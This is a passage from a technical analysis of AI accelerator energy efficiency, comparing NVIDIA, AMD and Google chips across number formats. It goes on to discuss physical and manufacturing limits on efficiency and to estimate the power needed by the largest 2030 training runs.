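| NVIDIA B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 2.3 | 4,500 | 4.5 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2025 | 1,100 | 2,250 | 2.0 | 4,500 | 4.1 |
| NVIDIA B300 in the GB300 | 2025 | 1,400 | 2,500 | 1.8 | 5,000 | 3.6 |
| NVIDIA Rubin, lower setting | 2026 | 1,800 | 4,000 | 2.2 | 17,500 | 9.7 |
| NVIDIA Rubin, higher setting | 2026 | 2,300 | 4,000 | 1.7 | 17,500 | 7.6 |
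| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 1,400 | 2,517 | 1.8 | 5,033 | 3.6 |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | above 1,400 | 5,030 | below 3.6 | 20,130 | below 14.4 |

The figures for Rubin's lower setting are probably slightly too high, because they divide the full peak rates by the reduced power.

If FP16 efficiency had grown 28% a year from the H100, it would have reached 3.8 trillion operations per joule by late 2026. Rubin reaches 1.7 to 2.2 trillion, so FP16 efficiency has grown only 5% to 12% a year since the H100 and not at all since the B200.

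At 8 bits, the same rate would have given 7.6 trillion operations per joule. Rubin matches this at its higher power setting and exceeds it by 28% at the lower one. Annual growth since the H100 is 28% to 36%.

FP32 efficiency on ordinary cores, which Epoch's 2023 study measured, has fallen in NVIDIA's flagship GPUs. Rubin performs 130 trillion FP32 operations per second, or 57 to 72 billion per joule, compared with 96 billion per joule for the H100. Epoch's trend covered many kinds of chip, so one line of flagships doesn't refute it, and AMD's MI355X reaches 112 billion. But applying the 26% annual rate to NVIDIA's flagship would have predicted about 240 billion by now.

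### AMD and Google

AMD's figures also show 8-bit speed growing faster than 16-bit speed. The MI355X runs FP8 twice as fast as FP16, the usual ratio. Its successor, the MI455X, launched in July 2026 and runs FP8 four times as fast as FP16. Nvidia's ratio rose from 2 for the B200 to 4.4 for Rubin. The two largest suppliers of AI GPUs thus shifted their designs toward 8-bit arithmetic in the same year.

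A comparison in Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* makes AMD's shift look smaller than it was. It lists the MI355X at 10,000 trillion FLOP/s in MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which blocks of numbers share a scale, but AMD's brochure gives about half that for dense 8-bit arithmetic. The lower figure is evidently right, because according to AMD's white paper, the MI455X has four times its predecessor's peak in MXFP8.

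The MI455X's efficiency depends on how much power it uses. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* says its performance requires more power, and the MI355X already needed up to 1,400 watts. To be 28% more efficient than the MI355X at 16 bits, the new chip would have to stay below about 2,200 watts. To reach the 3.8 trillion operations per joule projected from the H100, it would have to use about 1,320 watts, less than the MI355X's maximum. At 8 bits, it would be 28% more efficient than the MI355X even at 4,300 watts.

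Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, is harder to compare with the trend. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports that Google says the new generation has twice the performance per watt of its predecessor, Ironwood. The chips' peak FLOP/s suggest that much or all of this gain comes from a new number format.

According to ServeTheHome, a full TPU 8t system has 9,600 chips and does 121 quintillion FP4 operations a second, or 12,600 trillion per chip. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists an Ironwood system of 9,216 chips at 42.5 quintillion, or 4,600 trillion per chip. That appears to be an 8-bit rate, since XPU.pub describes Ironwood's FP8 speed and power as similar to those of NVIDIA's Blackwell. Google Cloud says that FP4 doubles the speed of the TPU 8t's matrix units, so the chip's 8-bit rate should be about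 6,300 trillion, only 37% above Ironwood's.

If the doubled performance per watt compares FP4 on the new chip with FP8 on the old one, efficiency at 8 bits has not improved. If it compares both chips at 8 bits, the TPU 8t must run 37% faster on about a third less power, which would be unusual for a new flagship. The first reading seems more likely. However, Google also credits better liquid cooling for the gain, so the comparison may be between whole systems rather than chips.

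### Whether the causes of growth persist

16-bit efficiency grew between the V100 and the H100 because each transistor used less energy per clock cycle and NVIDIA fitted more tensor-core arithmetic into each billion transistors. The same calculation for Rubin shows which of these trends continued.

Chu and colleagues report that Rubin has 336 billion transistors and a clock speed of 2.38 GHz. At 1,800 to 2,300 watts, each transistor uses an average of 2.3 to 2.9 attojoules per cycle, compared with 4.4 in the H100. This reduction alone would have raised efficiency by 11% to 18% a year, in line with the earlier 15%.

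Between the H100 and Rubin, the number of FP16 operations per clock cycle for every billion transistors fell from about 6,250 to about 5,000. For FP8, the number rose from 12,500 to 21,900. Chu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's tensor cores for FP8 and FP4 but left it unchanged for 16-bit formats, because it expects most training and other AI work to move to the smaller formats.

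The slowdown after 2024 therefore came from a design choice by NVIDIA, similar to its shift from FP32 to FP16 tensor cores in 2017, and not from a sudden failure in manufacturing. Efficiency in a number format seems to improve quickly while that format is the main one for training and slowly once a smaller one replaces it. If this pattern holds, gains in 8-bit efficiency will slow next, as designers turn to 4 bits. The B300, which improved on the B200 mainly in FP4, was an early sign of this.

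Koomey's record supports a more optimistic view. Efficiency kept growing after vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and Dennard scaling stopped contributing, because engineers found other ways to improve it. A forecaster in 1970 who assumed that nothing would replace the known causes of growth would have been far too pessimistic. Anyone who now says that the gains from tensor cores and smaller number formats can't be repeated could be making the same mistake.

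But this supports continued growth, not a constant rate. After other improvements replaced Dennard scaling, efficiency grew 31% a year instead of 55%. The next improvement also may not raise peak FLOP/s per watt. Koomey and Sam Naffziger of AMD found that in the years up to 2016, efficiency in typical use improved faster than efficiency at peak output, because most computers spend their time idle and engineers worked on reducing idle power. Training GPUs are rarely idle, but better memory or networking could likewise save energy in a training run without changing the GPU's rated peak FLOP/s per watt.

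*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* argues that Koomey's trend is already flattening as chips approach a physical limit, while EPRI expects that theoretical limits won't constrain progress for at least another decade. Even if EPRI is right, the distance to a limit is weak evidence of how fast chips will approach it.

### Announced plans for 2027 and 2028

Chipmakers' plans are a better guide to the next two years than a fitted line, though they include more information about speed than about efficiency. NVIDIA plans to follow Rubin with Rubin Ultra in 2027. According to Wccftech, Rubin Ultra will have four dies, each about as large as chipmaking equipment can print, and perform 100,000 trillion FP4 operations a second. Rubin has two such dies and performs 50,000 trillion.

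Rubin Ultra doubles Rubin's speed by doubling the silicon, so performance per die is unchanged, and it will be more efficient than Rubin only if its power rises less than twofold. Del Sozzo and colleagues list multi-die GPUs among the short-term solutions whose returns may soon diminish. This concern is particularly serious for efficiency, because a second die adds power as well as speed.

The FP4 rates in these plans also assume that the chip can skip zeros in the data. Rubin's rate of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s applies to running trained models, and its dense rate, which doesn't count on skipping zeros, is 35,000 trillion. If the same proportion holds for Rubin Ultra, its dense rate will be about 70,000 trillion. Earlier NVIDIA GPUs needed the zeros to follow a fixed pattern, but Rubin detects zeros already in the data, so its actual speed depends on the data.

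AMD plans a new generation every year. Digital Citizen's *AMD Instinct MI455X Brings 432GB of HBM4* reports that the MI500 family is due in 2027 and the MI600 in 2028.

Rubin gives some idea of how reliable such plans are. Wccftech reported a planned FP8 rate of 1.2 quintillion FLOP/s for a full rack, and NVIDIA now lists 1.26 quintillion, 5% more. Power changed more, from early guidance of about 1,800 watts per GPU to a current maximum of 2,300. An efficiency estimate based on the early guidance would have been about right for the lower power setting but more than 20% too high for the 2,300-watt maximum.

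### How far ahead six years is

The six-year projection is based on fourteen years of data, but NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have had tensor cores for only the last seven. A longer record would not necessarily make the projection more accurate. In 2000, a forecaster would have had half a century of data showing that computing efficiency doubled about every 1.57 years. Projecting that rate to 2006 gives a 14-fold gain. At the rate Koomey later found for the years after 2000, the gain was about fivefold, so the projection would have been almost three times too high.

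The confidence intervals that accompany growth rates also understate how uncertain a particular future chip is. Let s be the typical distance between a chip and the fitted line on the log scale, n the number of chips, t̄ their average release date and S the sum of (tᵢ − t̄)². The standard errors for the slope, for the line at a future date t₀, and for one new chip at that date are

slope: s / √S

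line at t₀: s × √(1/n + (t₀ − t̄)²/S)

one new chip at t₀: s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)²/S)

The estimates of the slope and the line become more precise as the sample grows. The extra 1 in the last formula doesn't shrink, because it represents the scatter of individual chips, and a new chip will deviate from the trend however well the analyst knows it.

For Del Sozzo and colleagues' 18 GPUs, an R² of 0.96 implies that s is about 0.5, so a typical chip's efficiency is above or below the line by a factor of about 1.7. The 90% interval for annual growth is only 49% to 62%, but by 2030 the interval for the line extends to a factor of 1.8 in each direction. The interval for a single new chip extends to a factor of about 3 in each direction, so its highest value is roughly nine times its lowest.

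This scatter matters for forecasts of the largest training runs because each run typically uses one or two chip models, too few for deviations from the trend to average out. Epoch avoids part of the problem by starting from a real chip, the H100, rather than from the fitted line, but then assumes that the chips of 2030 will deviate from the trend by as much as the H100 did. All of these intervals also depend on the same straight line continuing to apply. They don't allow for a bend like the one in 2000 or a jump like the one in 2017, so the true uncertainty is larger.

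One argument for a short projection is that an error in the growth rate has limited time to compound. If the true rate is 20% a year instead of 28%, the gain over six years is 3.0x instead of 4.4x, a smaller difference than that between two number formats on the same chip.

More than two of the six years have also passed, so the remaining gap is easier to judge. Epoch's fourfold gain over the H100 would be 5.7 trillion FP16 operations per joule. 16-bit efficiency has not grown for two years, and it would have to grow 37% to 48% a year from Rubin's level for chips released by late 2029 to reach this target. Epoch's separate factor of 2 for 8-bit training raises the target to 11.3 trillion FP8 operations per joule. Rubin is already at 7.6 to 9.7 trillion, so growth of 5% to 14% a year would be enough.

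## Physical and manufacturing limits on efficiency by 2030

Physical limits allow much more than a fourfold gain. The most detailed estimate is that conventional chips could become at most about 200 times as efficient as the H100, which would take 12 years even if efficiency grew 55% a year. Manufacturing is the tighter constraint, because TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's GPUs, is reducing transistor power at a pace that raises efficiency by only about 15% a year.

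### The least energy an operation can take

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum number of operations per joule for CMOS chips, the kind of digital chip that includes all current GPUs. They add up two costs for each operation, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

In the first term, Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of transistors that switch. In the second, N wires charge to the supply voltage V. The wires have average length L and capacitance C per unit length. Ho and colleagues considered leakage but left it out because modern transistors leak too little to affect the result much.

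The lower limit on Q starts from the Landauer bound. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and by the laws of thermodynamics this must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.003 attojoules.

A real switch needs more energy than the Landauer bound, because at the bound random thermal motion would constantly flip it. Ho and colleagues assume it needs 10 to 350 times as much. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical minimum at about 0.4 attojoules, which is within that range. It calculates that one of today's most advanced transistors uses 30 to 50 attojoules per switch, roughly a hundred times that minimum.

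| Quantity | Assumed range at the limit | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per switch, Q | 0.03–1 aJ | Landauer bound plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches and wires per 4-bit operation, N | 30–3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch at a time; control circuits add more |
| Wire capacitance, C | 20–200 pF per meter | About 200 today |
| Average wire length, L | 12.5–190 nm | Five times the width or spacing of future transistors |
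| Supply voltage, V | 0.1–0.6 V | About 0.7 today |

With every quantity at the geometric midpoint of its range, switching and wires each use about 50 attojoules, and a chip would do 9 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Because the ranges are too wide for a single value to tell us much, Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values for all the quantities, treating each order of magnitude within a range as equally likely and allowing for unknown correlations.

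The results have a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule and a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. The mean is about half the simple midpoint because a high sampled value for either energy component can multiply the total energy, while a low one can only remove that component's share.

To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues divide by 16, since a multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits. This gives a 16-bit ceiling of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². One standard deviation either way gives 41x to 1,040x, which their summary of the paper rounds to 50x to 1,000x. There is thus roughly a one-in-six chance that the true headroom is below 41x.

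The headroom estimate depends heavily on the division by 16. Data-sheet rates suggest that energy per operation falls only in proportion to the number of bits, and dividing by 4 instead would raise the headroom to about 830x. Comparing 4-bit rates directly avoids having to choose a divisor. NVIDIA's Rubin performs 15 to 19 trillion FP4 operations per joule, depending on its power setting, which leaves headroom of 240x to 310x.

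*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* gives a much lower ceiling on efficiency. It puts the minimum energy for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation, a seventh of what the H100 uses at 16 bits. It cites Ho and colleagues, but their own 16-bit estimate is 3.4 femtojoules. Rubin's FP4 rate already implies 51 to 66 femtojoules, so 100 can't be the minimum for every number format.

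### How long the headroom lasts

At a constant growth rate g, a headroom of H lasts ln H / ln(1 + g) years. Counting from the H100's release in September 2022 gives these dates:

| Annual growth | 50x headroom | 207x headroom | 1,000x headroom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28% | 16 years (2038) | 22 years (2044) | 28 years (2050) |
| 40% | 12 years (2034) | 16 years (2038) | 21 years (2043) |
| 55% | 9 years (2031) | 12 years (2034) | 16 years (2038) |

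Even the fastest growth and the smallest headroom in the table don't bring chips to the limit by 2030. However, growth could slow well before then. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, builds in such a slowdown for computation per dollar. It multiplies the growth rate by the share of the distance to the limit that remains, measured on a log scale:

(ln H_max − ln H) / (ln H_max − ln H₀)

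Here H is the current level, H₀ the starting level and H_max the limit. Applying the same rule to energy efficiency, with 28% initial growth and 207x of headroom, gives a gain of 3.6x over six years, compared with 4.4x if growth stayed constant. With 50x of headroom, the gain is 3.4x. A gradual slowdown would therefore have a limited effect on a 2030 forecast, and in GATE more research spending can offset it.

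Past slowdowns were less gradual. Dennard scaling had already ended by 2010, even though that year's C2050 was about 17,000 times below the limit for 32-bit arithmetic, calculated by the same rule as the 16-bit ceiling. It ended because the transistors of the time leaked current at low voltages. An estimate of the ultimate limit can't be used to predict when the next such obstacle will appear.

Cost can also keep chips far from the limit. Some of the remaining efficiency gains would come from running chips at much lower voltages, which requires more chips for the same work. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Halving its power would save $1,500, too little to justify buying many more chips. Efficiency is worth more to developers who can't get enough power at any price, as is increasingly true of the largest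 AI companies.

### The 2022 forecast of a plateau

In 2022, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimated a much nearer limit. Its model predicts a GPU's FP32 speed on ordinary cores from transistor size and the number of cores, using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It extends the trends in both until transistors can't get smaller, at around 0.7 to 3 nanometers, and cores can't be built with fewer transistors. The median dates for these two limits were 2030 and 2033. Speed would then level off at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

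Rubin's FP32 speed, 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, is already inside that range. Its tensor cores reach 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in dense FP16, four times the top of the range, and almost nine times their FP16 speed in FP4. Because the model excluded tensor cores, its forecast for ordinary cores may be right without limiting AI training. The model also left out power, so a plateau in the speed it predicts would not necessarily be a plateau in FLOP/s per watt.

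Another weakness is that the model used the name of the manufacturing process as a measure of transistor size. In a "3 nm" process, neighboring transistor gates are about 48 nanometers apart. Ho and colleagues cite an industry roadmap in which this spacing falls only to 38 nanometers by 2037.

Transistors are shrinking much more slowly than the names of manufacturing processes suggest. If the names were real dimensions, going from 3 to 1.4 nanometers would fit 4.6 times as many transistors into the same area, but TSMC's figures for the corresponding processes imply about 1.4 times as many. Transistors could keep shrinking for years after the names reach 0.7 nanometers.

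### What TSMC can manufacture

TSMC reports how much less power each new process uses than an older one at the same speed. A 30% reduction in power raises operations per joule by 43%.

The figures for N2P (an improved 2 nm process), A16 and A14 come from TSMC. The figure for N3E, the main 3 nm process, is from AnandTech's *TSMC's Roadmap at a Glance*, and the current dates for A16 and A14 are from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). The ten-year comparison is from a TSMC slide in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14*, which also gives A14's saving as 27% rather than "up to 30%".

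| Change of process | Volume production | Power saving at the same speed | Gain in operations per joule | Annual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N5 to N3E | 2020 to 2023 | 34% | 1.5x | 15% |
| N3E to N2P | 2023 to 2026 | 36% | 1.6x | 16% |
| N2P to A16 | 2026 to 2027 | 15–20% | 1.2x | 18–25% |
| N2 to A14 | 2025 to 2028 | 27–30% | 1.4x | 11–13% |
| N7 to A14 | 2018 to 2028 | 76% | 4.2x | 15% |

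The ten-year rate is the most reliable, because the shorter ones depend heavily on the choice of processes and dates. At 15% a year, efficiency would grow 2.3x in six years, compared with 4.4x at 28%. To reach 4.4x, design, packaging or number formats would have to supply the remaining factor of 1.9, or about 11% a year. The split was almost the same between the V100 and the H100, when lower energy per transistor contributed 14% a year and more tensor-core arithmetic per transistor contributed 11%.

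TSMC's percentages are probably optimistic for a whole GPU because they apply when the designer uses the entire improvement to lower power, while NVIDIA has usually used some of it to raise clock speed. Better design software can add a little. The TSMC slide lists a further 7% saving from optimized layout and wiring.

Manufacturing improvements also reach GPUs in steps, since NVIDIA doesn't use every process. 凤凰网's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites supply-chain sources who say NVIDIA will skip the standard 2 nm process and build its Feynman generation on A16, for release in the second half of 2028. A16 should use 40% to 46% less power than N3P, the 3 nm process behind Rubin. If that applied to the whole chip, efficiency would rise by a factor of 1.65 to 1.86 in two years, or 29% to 36% a year.

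This would put Rubin's 8-bit rate at 12.5 to 18 trillion operations per joule, above the 11.3 trillion that Epoch's projection implies for 2030. The 16-bit rate would reach only 2.9 to 4.1 trillion, well short of 5.7 trillion. A12, the successor to A16 for AI chips, enters production in 2029, probably too late for most of the chips used in 2030 training runs.

### Memory and links between chips

A new manufacturing process mainly reduces the energy used by the transistors. The energy used to move data falls more slowly. Ho and colleagues found that the capacitance of a given length of wire stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimeter in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Sending a bit a fixed distance across a chip therefore takes less energy only if the voltage falls.

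*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao et al., 2026) collected measured energy costs for the parts of an A100 and used them to predict the energy of whole training runs. The predictions were off by an average of 4.4% on one GPU and 3.0% on several, so the component costs are probably about right.

| Step on an A100 | Energy, pJ | Equivalent number of FP16 tensor-core operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One FP16 operation on a tensor core | 0.70 | 1 |
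| One FP16 operation on an ordinary core | 13 | 19 |
| Reading a byte from memory beside the cores | 13 | 18 |
| Reading a byte from the chip's shared L2 cache | 38 | 54 |
| Sending a byte to another GPU | 64 | 91 |
| Reading a byte from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 105 | 150 |

HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit next to the GPU in the same package. About a third of the 105 picojoules goes to the memory and its link. The rest goes to moving the data through the GPU, so better memory chips alone can't eliminate most of this energy use.

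An A100's tensor cores use 218 watts at their peak rate, and its HBM uses another 214 watts at full speed. The total of 432 watts exceeds the chip's 400-watt TDP, even before counting caches, leakage and other power use. The chip can therefore reach its peak FLOP/s per watt only when its memory is partly idle.

Improving arithmetic alone will raise a future chip's overall efficiency by a smaller factor, because reading memory also uses energy. On the A100's figures, a workload that does 300 operations for each byte it reads from HBM uses 0.70 picojoules per operation for arithmetic and 0.35 for memory, or 1.05 in total. Making arithmetic four times as efficient would cut the total to 0.525, a gain of only 2x. If memory energy halved as well, the gain would be 3x. Narrower number formats partly avoid this problem because they reduce both the bytes read and the energy used for arithmetic.

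A GPU can draw nearly full power while doing little arithmetic. *AMMA* (2026) proposes a chip specialized in attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to earlier ones. It reports that an H100 doing this step for a single long text used 5% of its arithmetic capacity but drew 693 of its 700 watts. The memory took less than 200 watts and static power 125, leaving about 370 for the caches, wiring and control circuits. This is an extreme case, because training in large batches reuses data far more and so spends a larger share of its power on arithmetic.

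Data movement therefore weakens the forecast for Feynman. If the new process reduced only half of Rubin's power use, efficiency would rise by 25% to 30% instead of 65% to 86%. Without design improvements from NVIDIA, 8-bit efficiency would then be 9.5 to 12.6 trillion operations per joule, a range that includes Epoch's 11.3 trillion.

Packaging can improve efficiency by shortening the distance data travels. TSMC (2026) plans packages with about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks in 2028, and stacks of two A14 chips in 2029. Feynman should also have stacked chips and custom HBM, according to the Chinese report. But as with Rubin Ultra, putting more silicon in a package does not in itself raise peak efficiency.

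Some hardware improvements could save energy in training without raising peak FLOP/s per watt. Karfakis and colleagues simulated training a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 A100s with twice the memory. Energy per token fell by 28%, because the GPUs no longer had to discard and recalculate intermediate results and could divide the work more efficiently. With the original training setup, doubling memory capacity, memory speed or arithmetic speed saved at most 6% of the energy.

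### Optical links and other kinds of computing

Of the less conventional options, optical links are the closest to widespread use. Data centers already send data between racks as light, through modules that plug into the equipment. In 2026, TSMC is starting production of a version that sits inside the chip package and is twice as power-efficient as a pluggable module. It should be common by 2030, but it reduces the power used for communication between racks, not for arithmetic or HBM. If optical modules used 10% of a data center's power, halving that would save 5% of the total.

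Ho and colleagues' model excludes analog circuits, computing inside memory and reversible logic, which recovers energy instead of turning it into heat. These approaches could in principle exceed the limit they calculated. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that efficiency could improve about a millionfold if chips approach the Landauer bound, and more with reversible computing.

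Neither analog circuits nor neuromorphic chips are likely to matter for training by 2030. Mamaluy and colleagues favor analog circuits, which replace the thousands of switches in a digital multiplication with a few movements of charge, but they note that this requires redesigned transistors and wiring. Existing neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's sparse signaling, have too little throughput to train large models, and they lose most of their efficiency advantage on dense matrix multiplication.

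The US Department of Energy has a roadmap for making microelectronics 100 times as efficient within a decade, an improvement of 58% a year. A technology that contributes to that goal in the mid-2030s would come too late for the 2030 training runs, whose chips are mostly already in development.

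## What the efficiency rate implies for the power of 2030 training runs

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of six nuclear reactors. One input to that estimate is a projected fourfold gain in chip efficiency. Published rates of efficiency growth range from 26% to 55% a year, for which the same calculation gives 5.6 GW and 1.6 GW respectively. The assumed growth in training computation, which recent evidence has made less certain, has a larger effect on the result.

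### Epoch's calculation

The starting point is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch assumes 1,700 watts per GPU, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so the run needed 16,000 × 1,700 W, or about 27 megawatts (MW).

The computation in the largest training runs had been growing 4.1x a year. Six more years at that rate multiply it by 4.1⁶ = 4,750, which Epoch rounds to 5,000, for a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Epoch then divides by 4 for more efficient chips, by 2 for 8-bit arithmetic and by 3 for longer runs, since training times had grown 20% a year:

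27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) = 5.6 GW

Epoch counts all 24x as a gain in power efficiency, but part of it comes from longer training runs, which spread the same energy over more days and so need a smaller cluster and grid connection. Energy per operation falls only eightfold, and the 2030 run would use about 625 times as much energy as Llama's.

The table replaces the factor of 4 with six years of growth at other rates and keeps everything else the same. The last column gives the largest run possible with 5 GW at each rate.

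| Annual growth in chip efficiency | Gain over six years | Power for 2 × 10²⁹ operations, GW | Largest run on 5 GW, operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1x | 22.5 | 0.4 × 10²⁹ |
| 26% | 4.0x | 5.6 | 1.8 × 10²⁹ |
| 28% | 4.4x | 5.1 | 2.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 40% | 7.5x | 3.0 | 3.3 × 10²⁹ |
| 55% | 13.9x | 1.6 | 6.2 × 10²⁹ |

The 55% row is too optimistic, because that rate includes the one-time jump from tensor cores.

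Which of the other rates holds affects whether the run could fit on a single campus. Epoch considered 2 to 5 GW feasible for one campus by 2030. At 40% growth the run would fit comfortably, while at 26% or 28% it would need slightly more than 5 GW. Epoch also estimated that the best-supplied US developer could gather about 8 GW across several sites, with a range of 2 to 45 GW. The run would need less than 8 GW at any of the historical growth rates, but almost three times that much with no efficiency gains.

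The 0% row is already out of date. According to data sheets, NVIDIA's Rubin does 5.4 to 6.9 times as many operations per joule at 8 bits as the H100 does at 16 bits. A 2030 run on Rubin GPUs would therefore need 6.5 to 8.3 GW under Epoch's other assumptions.

### The 2025 forecast

In August 2025, EPRI published a second forecast, which Epoch researchers prepared. The two are therefore not independent. The newer one works with annual growth factors:

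power growth = compute growth / (duration growth × efficiency growth)

For example, if each year compute grows 4x, training times grow 26% and efficiency grows 40%, then power grows by 4 / (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27x a year. That is close to the 2.2x annual growth that EPRI measured for the largest training runs since 2018.

For the years to 2030, EPRI assumed that training compute would grow 4.2x a year, with a range of 3.6x to 4.9x. It assumed that efficiency would grow 33% to 52% a year and training times 10% to 20% a year. The upper efficiency figure includes a switch to 8-bit training. EPRI then repeatedly drew random values for all three and calculated the resulting growth in power. The median result was 2.6x a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2x and 2.9x.

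EPRI concluded that the largest training run will need 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The report's text starts from around 100 MW in early 2025, but the range matches the 80 MW in its appendix, since 80 MW × 2.2⁵ = 4.1 GW and 80 MW × 2.9⁵ = 16 GW. Starting from the 150 MW that xAI used for Grok-3, the largest known run at the time, the same growth would give 8 to 31 GW.

EPRI's forecast is higher than the one from 2024 because EPRI expects training times to grow more slowly, as many runs already take more than 100 days and developers don't want to fall behind competitors. It also starts from a higher power level, since Epoch's path from Llama's 27 MW would have reached only about 42 MW by the beginning of 2025. Chip efficiency doesn't explain the difference. Growth of 28% a year plus one doubling over six years amounts to 44% a year, near the middle of EPRI's range.

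Varying one input at a time, with the other two at the middle of their ranges, shows how much each one matters:

| Input | Range per year | Power in 2030, GW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute growth | 3.6x to 4.9x | 4.2 to 19 |
| Efficiency growth | 52% to 33% | 6.4 to 12.5 |
| Growth in training time | 20% to 10% | 7.2 to 11 |

If the three ranges are 90% intervals, compute growth accounts for nearly 80% of the variance in the logarithm of the result and efficiency for about 15%. This assumption reproduces EPRI's range of 2.2x to 2.9x, so it is probably close to what the simulation did. Better knowledge of chip efficiency alone would narrow the forecast only slightly.

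### From chips to whole data centers

A more explicit formula shows what else affects the result:

facility power = C × O / (T × U × E)

Here C is the number of operations in the run, T is its length in seconds, U is the utilization and E is the chip's peak operations per joule. O is the overhead factor, which is the facility's total power divided by the TDP of its GPUs. For Llama, C was 3.8 × 10²⁵, T was 72 days and O was 2.4, which implies a utilization of 39%. EPRI gives 30% to 40% as typical of large runs.

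A gain in E reduces facility power by the same factor only if O and U don't change. Both forecasts make that assumption.

Epoch's 2024 overhead factor multiplied 1.96 for servers and networking by 1.2 for cooling and power losses. In December 2025, Epoch AI made a new estimate from the specifications of NVIDIA's GB200 systems. Other server components multiply the GPUs' power by 1.53, equipment outside the servers by another 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses by 1.4:

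1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

GPUs account for about 41% of a data center's power at peak operation. The rest of the servers take 22%, other computing equipment 9%, and cooling and losses about 29%. Epoch AI similarly multiplies chip power by 2.5 to estimate that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW.

Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives GPUs a higher share, 50% to 60% of the energy used in cloud companies' large data centers. The difference is probably partly because the earlier figure describes peak power and this one describes energy use over time. Cooling systems have to handle the hottest days, so their share is larger at the peak than on average. Replacing the factor of 1.4 with 1.1, the yearly average Google reports, would raise the GPUs' share to 52%.

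If GPUs do four times as much work per watt and the other equipment needs a constant number of watts per watt of GPU, the whole facility also does four times as much work per watt, even if GPUs use a small share of its power. The gain is smaller if other processors, switches and storage instead need constant power per operation. They use about 43% of the power that goes to computing equipment, so quadrupling GPU efficiency would improve that equipment's overall efficiency only 1/(0.57/4 + 0.43) = 1.75 times. Epoch's 2030 run would then need 13 GW.

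More encouragingly, the overhead factor for servers and networking fell from 1.96 for H100 clusters to 1.74 for GB200 systems, so the other equipment has improved at least as fast as the GPUs. NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt Rubin site implies a total overhead factor of only 1.4 at the lower power setting. Operating sites may need more power than the supplier plans for, but a lower factor would reduce the run's power proportionally. Cooling has less room to improve, since eliminating all cooling and electrical losses would cut Google's power use by only about 9%.

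### Utilization

EPRI found no clear trend in utilization and left it out. Epoch AI found a rise of 10% a year based on only 22 models, with a 90% interval of 0% to 20%. Six more years of 10% growth would raise Llama's utilization from 39% to 69% and cut the power of the 2030 run by 44%. That seems unlikely, because larger clusters spend more time moving data between chips.

Lower-precision formats also reduce utilization. If 8-bit training is only 1.33 times faster, as in NVIDIA's Llama 3 8B test, rather than twice as fast, Epoch's estimate rises from 5.6 to 8.5 GW. That is probably too pessimistic for a much larger model, but this correction changes the estimate much more than whether chip efficiency grows by 26% or 28% a year.

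Both forecasts are for the capacity a site must have, which is higher than its actual consumption. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers draw around 70% of their rated power on average. Higher utilization could raise that average but would have little effect on the peak that a grid connection must support.

### Efficiency across AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimated the efficiency of entire sites, using 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Peak 16-bit FLOP/s per watt of facility power rose 1.34x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.25x to 1.43x. At that rate, efficiency would rise 5.8x over six years, and Epoch's 2030 run would draw 3.9 GW.

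The result is limited evidence about overhead, because owners had reported power for only 15% of the systems in the full dataset. For the others, Pilz and colleagues multiplied chip TDP by a fixed 2.03 to account for other computing equipment, and by a factor for cooling and losses that fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. The falling factor contributes less than 2% a year, so nearly all the estimated growth comes from chip data sheets. Reported and calculated power agreed well where both were available, with a correlation of 0.97.

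The study's main advantage is that it counts chips when owners installed them in their largest machines, instead of counting every chip on the market at its release date. The estimated growth of 34% a year is between Epoch's 28% and the 40% for leading chips.

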